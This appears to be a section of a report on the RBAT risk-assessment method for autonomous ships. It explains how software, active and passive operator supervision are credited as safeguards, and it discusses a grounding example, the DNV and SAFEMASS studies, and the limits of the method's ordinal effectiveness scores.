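The formula also explains why passive supervision may lower effectiveness by one level in many scenarios, as Kvinnesland and colleagues warn. A continuous watch adds a way to detect trouble, but an operator on standby depends on an alarm raised by software that the analyst may already have counted.

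Like active supervision, passive supervision can still add a level if the alarm comes from an independent system that the analyst has not already counted and the operator has time to respond. Active supervision adds nothing if the operator has no independent information to watch.

### The missing voyage plan

Kvinnesland and colleagues show the scoring with their grounding example, in which the ship has no valid voyage plan. The ship has some built-in protection, because the plan's format should let the navigation system recognise an invalid plan and hold position. The analysis then considers three further measures:

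| Measure | Supervision mode | Credited? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collision-avoidance software detects the danger, and the navigation system steers clear or holds position | Software | Yes |
| The operator notices the danger on cameras, radar or the electronic chart, and makes the ship steer clear or hold position | Active | Yes |
| The electronic chart raises a grounding alarm and the operator responds, or the navigation system holds position when a timer runs out | Passive, then software | No |

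The alarm is not counted as reducing risk because a single cause might disable both it and the collision-avoidance software. With the other two measures added to the built-in protection, effectiveness is High and the predicted risk is Medium. The later steps in the fallback chain are not counted in this case either, because the difficulty is detecting the danger.

The navigation system is part of both the built-in protection and the first measure, an overlap RBAT normally forbids for software. The exception for frequently used measures might apply, since ships may often hold position in normal operation and the two detection methods look different. This justification is missing from the example, but a real application should include it.

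Kvinnesland and colleagues do not rework the example for other supervision modes. The following results are inferences from their rules.

Without active supervision, the operator's watch no longer counts as a safeguard. Only the collision-avoidance software remains, so effectiveness falls from High to Medium. The grounding alarm cannot replace the watch because it might fail together with the software. If further analysis showed that the alarm and the software were independent, the alarm would count and effectiveness would return to High.

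**With the operator watching but no software supervisor,** effectiveness also falls to Medium. The grounding alarm no longer has to be independent of the collision-avoidance software, so it might count as a second measure and restore the High rating. But the operator's sources include the same electronic chart, so the analyst would have to show that the operator could detect the danger from the cameras or radar alone.

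**Without either,** only the grounding alarm is left. Effectiveness is Medium if it passes all the criteria and Moderate if it does not.

The risk was already Medium when effectiveness was High. Weaker protection cannot lower it, so in each case it would stay at Medium or rise to High.

In this example, the operator's watch and the collision-avoidance software each count for one level on the effectiveness scale. The scale does not show their different strengths, so a designer who can afford only one cannot choose between them using the scale alone.

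### Trying RBAT on ship designs

DNV tested the method on three concepts, which EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022) describes:

- three uncrewed cargo ships on short sea routes, supervised from shore;
- ten small, uncrewed passenger ferries between central Oslo and the island of Hovedøya, also supervised from shore;
- three car and passenger ferries with a crew on the bridge, software to help them navigate, and machinery controlled from shore.

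In workshops, DNV's own specialists entered each design's voyage phases, functions and supervisors into the tool. They then discussed what could go wrong and whether the proposed measures would work in the local conditions. They concluded that RBAT could identify and address the main challenges but did not distinguish well enough between the risk levels of different scenarios. Much of the later revision dealt with how to judge independence.

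Later tests and real projects had similar problems. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that users found analysing protective measures the hardest part of RBAT. The developers added the list of detection methods, advice on choosing between active and passive supervision, and rules on how software and people can take part in several measures. Some of the rules that matter most to the supervision mode are therefore recent.

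These trials suggest that specialists can use the method and that it prompts useful questions. The trials cannot show whether two independent teams would give the same ship the same score, or whether ships with better scores have fewer accidents. No published study seems to address either question.

### SAFEMASS and the operator's part in a collision

EMSA had already commissioned the SAFEMASS study from the same company, then DNV GL. One part, by Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) in *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, covers three identical uncrewed container ships sailing between Gothenburg, Sweden, and Frederikshavn, Denmark. Each is 80 metres long and takes about five hours to cross at 10 knots. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervise all three from shore.

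Specialists spent two days identifying hazards, and the researchers arranged most of them in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. RBAT works in the other direction, from a failure to whatever might still prevent the accident.

The accident at the top of the tree is a failure to avoid a collision. A ship has to detect another vessel, work out what it is doing, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. At each stage, the software can fail and the operator may be able to correct it. The operator can fail by not noticing the software's failure, or by noticing it but being unable to correct it. A separate branch covers a complete loss of supervision, for example through a broken data link or an empty control room.

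Øie and colleagues put no probabilities on the tree because they had no valid data and did not think expert judgement would give reliable estimates. SAFEMASS therefore has no figures for how often operators would respond correctly. The researchers also did not estimate response times in seconds or minutes. They adapted an ISO scale on which the delay is close to zero under full monitoring, relatively short if the operator stays at or near the controls, and longer if the operator is merely available in the control room.

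A hypothetical example shows why the two kinds of operator failure matter. Suppose the software misses 10 of every 10,000 vessels. If an operator watching independently notices 90% of those 10, one goes unnoticed. If the operator is sharing attention among three ships and notices 30%, seven go unnoticed. If the operator is waiting for an alarm from the software that missed the vessels, all 10 go unnoticed.

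Misidentifying a vessel can be worse than failing to identify it. The software alerts the operator when it cannot identify a vessel, but if it mistakes a fishing boat for a cargo ship, it raises no alarm and plans its next move on the wrong assumption. This was one of the study's main concerns, because one bridge operator cannot watch three ships all the time.

An alarm does not guarantee that the operator can resolve the situation either. In one example, the ship picks up a weak radar echo in high waves and then loses it. The operator has to search a large area of rough sea with the cameras, which may show no more than the software could already detect. Øie and colleagues therefore recommend that at least two systems each give the operator a good enough picture to detect and identify objects.

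The fault tree also includes ordinary reasons for the operator's absence, such as lunch, a toilet break, sudden illness or boredom. The engine operator might be able to cover, but only with the right training and instructions. RBAT has no separate branch for such absences, so an analyst has to consider them when deciding whether the operator's watch is available and reliable enough to count.

SAFEMASS has more specific advice than RBAT on supervision capacity:

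- set a strict limit on how many ships operators may control manually at once;
- have clear routines to keep somebody on watch at all times;
- keep an off-duty operator on call for illness or a sudden increase in work;
- train the engine operator to supervise navigation when the bridge operator is busy or absent;
- provide a second workstation elsewhere, or a portable device with the essential controls.

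The researchers judged that the centre, with two operators on duty, could take direct control of only one ship at a time. They suggested that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into a fallback state. This would free the bridge operator to deal with the emergency, but the other two ships could create new problems on a busy route by stopping or slowing down, so each ship's fallback would have to suit its surroundings.

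SAFEMASS also looked at ships with a crew on board but nobody on the bridge for long periods. The project's summary, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), lists many ways an alarm could go unanswered. The operator's portable device may have a flat battery, or the operator may be inside a tank. The operator may decide not to go to the bridge because the automation has always worked before.

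Øie recommends warning operators earlier when they are further from the bridge, and alerting an off-duty colleague if nobody acknowledges the alarm. If there is still no response after a set time, a system independent of the main navigation system should put the ship into a fallback state.

The missing-plan example does not follow that last recommendation, because the navigation system itself holds the ship's position when the timer runs out.

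### How far to trust the score

RBAT's effectiveness levels are *ordinal*, meaning that High is better than Medium but by no fixed amount. Each measure normally adds one level, whether it barely passes the criteria or passes them easily.

This can lead RBAT to rate a less reliable design above a more reliable one. Suppose one design has a single measure that fails once in 1,000 times, and a second has two independent measures that each fail once in 10 times, so both fail together once in 100. The second design is ten times as likely to fail, but if all the measures pass, RBAT rates its protection High and the first design's only Medium.

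Kvinnesland and colleagues let analysts argue that one especially reliable measure deserves two levels. Their example is an emergency stop that meets Performance Level d, a demanding grade in a machinery safety standard. Both designs would then be rated High, which is fairer but still hides the tenfold difference. An analyst could also reject the weaker measures as too unreliable, but RBAT sets no numerical threshold for doing so.

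An assessment can credit an operator's duty to watch even when the operator's attention fades. A watch that qualifies adds one level whether it covers a 40-minute port approach or a four-hour night watch, although vigilance research gives good reason to expect worse performance on the longer watch. An analyst might well have credited the watch on the *Royal Majesty* too.

As a safeguard, analysts using RBAT must test human involvement by asking whether the operator can perceive the situation, understand it, choose what to do and carry it out in time. They look for specific obstacles, such as too much information, misleading displays, conflicting goals or too little practice. Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a detailed human reliability analysis when analysts are unsure, and say that good training and procedures should not excuse a poor design.

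These checks could disqualify a watch that is documented but not kept in practice. A change in staffing can also disqualify a watch, as in RBAT's example of two ships entering port at once. But the list of obstacles does not mention fatigue or fading attention, and the closest item is that the operator can "easily" miss information. Even if a detailed analysis found that operators would miss one problem in 20, the analyst would still have to convert that rate into a pass or a fail. For long watches, it would be sensible to require simulator tests of the same length, with unannounced faults, before giving the watch any credit.

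**Measures that seem independent can fail together if they share a sensor.** Take the earlier case in which a position error makes the cargo ship appear 200 metres further from its berth than it is. Suppose an analyst had credited collision-avoidance software, a grounding alarm and the operator's watch, and so given a rating of Very high. If the software and the alarm both use the wrong position, only the operator's radar check is left, so the analyst can credit at most one measure.

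RBAT's rules are meant to prevent this mistake, so the missing-plan example gives the grounding alarm no credit. The example also includes a follow-up task to look for causes that might affect the collision-avoidance software, the navigation system and the operator's reading of the chart together. But an analyst can only rule out dependencies that somebody knows about. An analyst who relied on the autopilot manufacturer's description of the *Royal Majesty*'s system might have missed the relevant dependency.

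The method also analyses one failed function at a time and assumes that the others work. Kvinnesland and colleagues reason that an essential function, such as power management, is more likely to fail alone than at the same time as something else. This is reasonable for unrelated faults but less convincing for common causes such as a fire, so the check for independence has to cover such causes.

The level of detail in the analysis can change the assessed risk. If analysts treat a large function as one unit, they assign it the risk of its most critical part. If they divide it and find parts that can supervise each other, the rating may improve without any change to the ship. The improvement can be genuine, but a designer with a disappointing score also has a reason to keep dividing, so a reviewer should ask for evidence of each new separation.

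RBAT allows other ways to calculate risk when the standard scale fits badly. If the cause is unrelated to software, an analyst may be able to estimate its probability and use a conventional risk matrix. A designer can also try to prove that a critical control function is unusually reliable. According to the European Commission's draft, this could be extremely cumbersome and might require components that the maritime industry cannot get.

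A further option applies to measures that the ship uses regularly, such as holding position. Suppose the ship needs this measure in an emergency ten times a year, and that it is out of order for 20 of the year's 8,760 hours. If the two are unrelated, the chance that it is unavailable in a given emergency is about 0.23%. Over a year, that comes to

10 × 20/8,760 ≈ 2.3%,

or about once in 44 years. In RBAT's conventional matrix, this is a Medium risk if the worst outcome is one serious injury, and a High risk if it is a death. The calculation distinguishes between good and bad equipment in a way that counting measures cannot. But it needs an estimate of how often emergencies will occur, which is the kind of number that RBAT's standard approach avoids for software. Kvinnesland and colleagues ask for conservative estimates and careful documentation.

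Many scenarios end up as Medium risks because the number of independent measures is limited. The analyst should then compare the scenario with the same failure on a conventional ship with a normal crew. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. For the cargo ship, the analyst would ask whether an ROC operator would notice the excessive speed as early as an officer on the bridge and could do as much about it.
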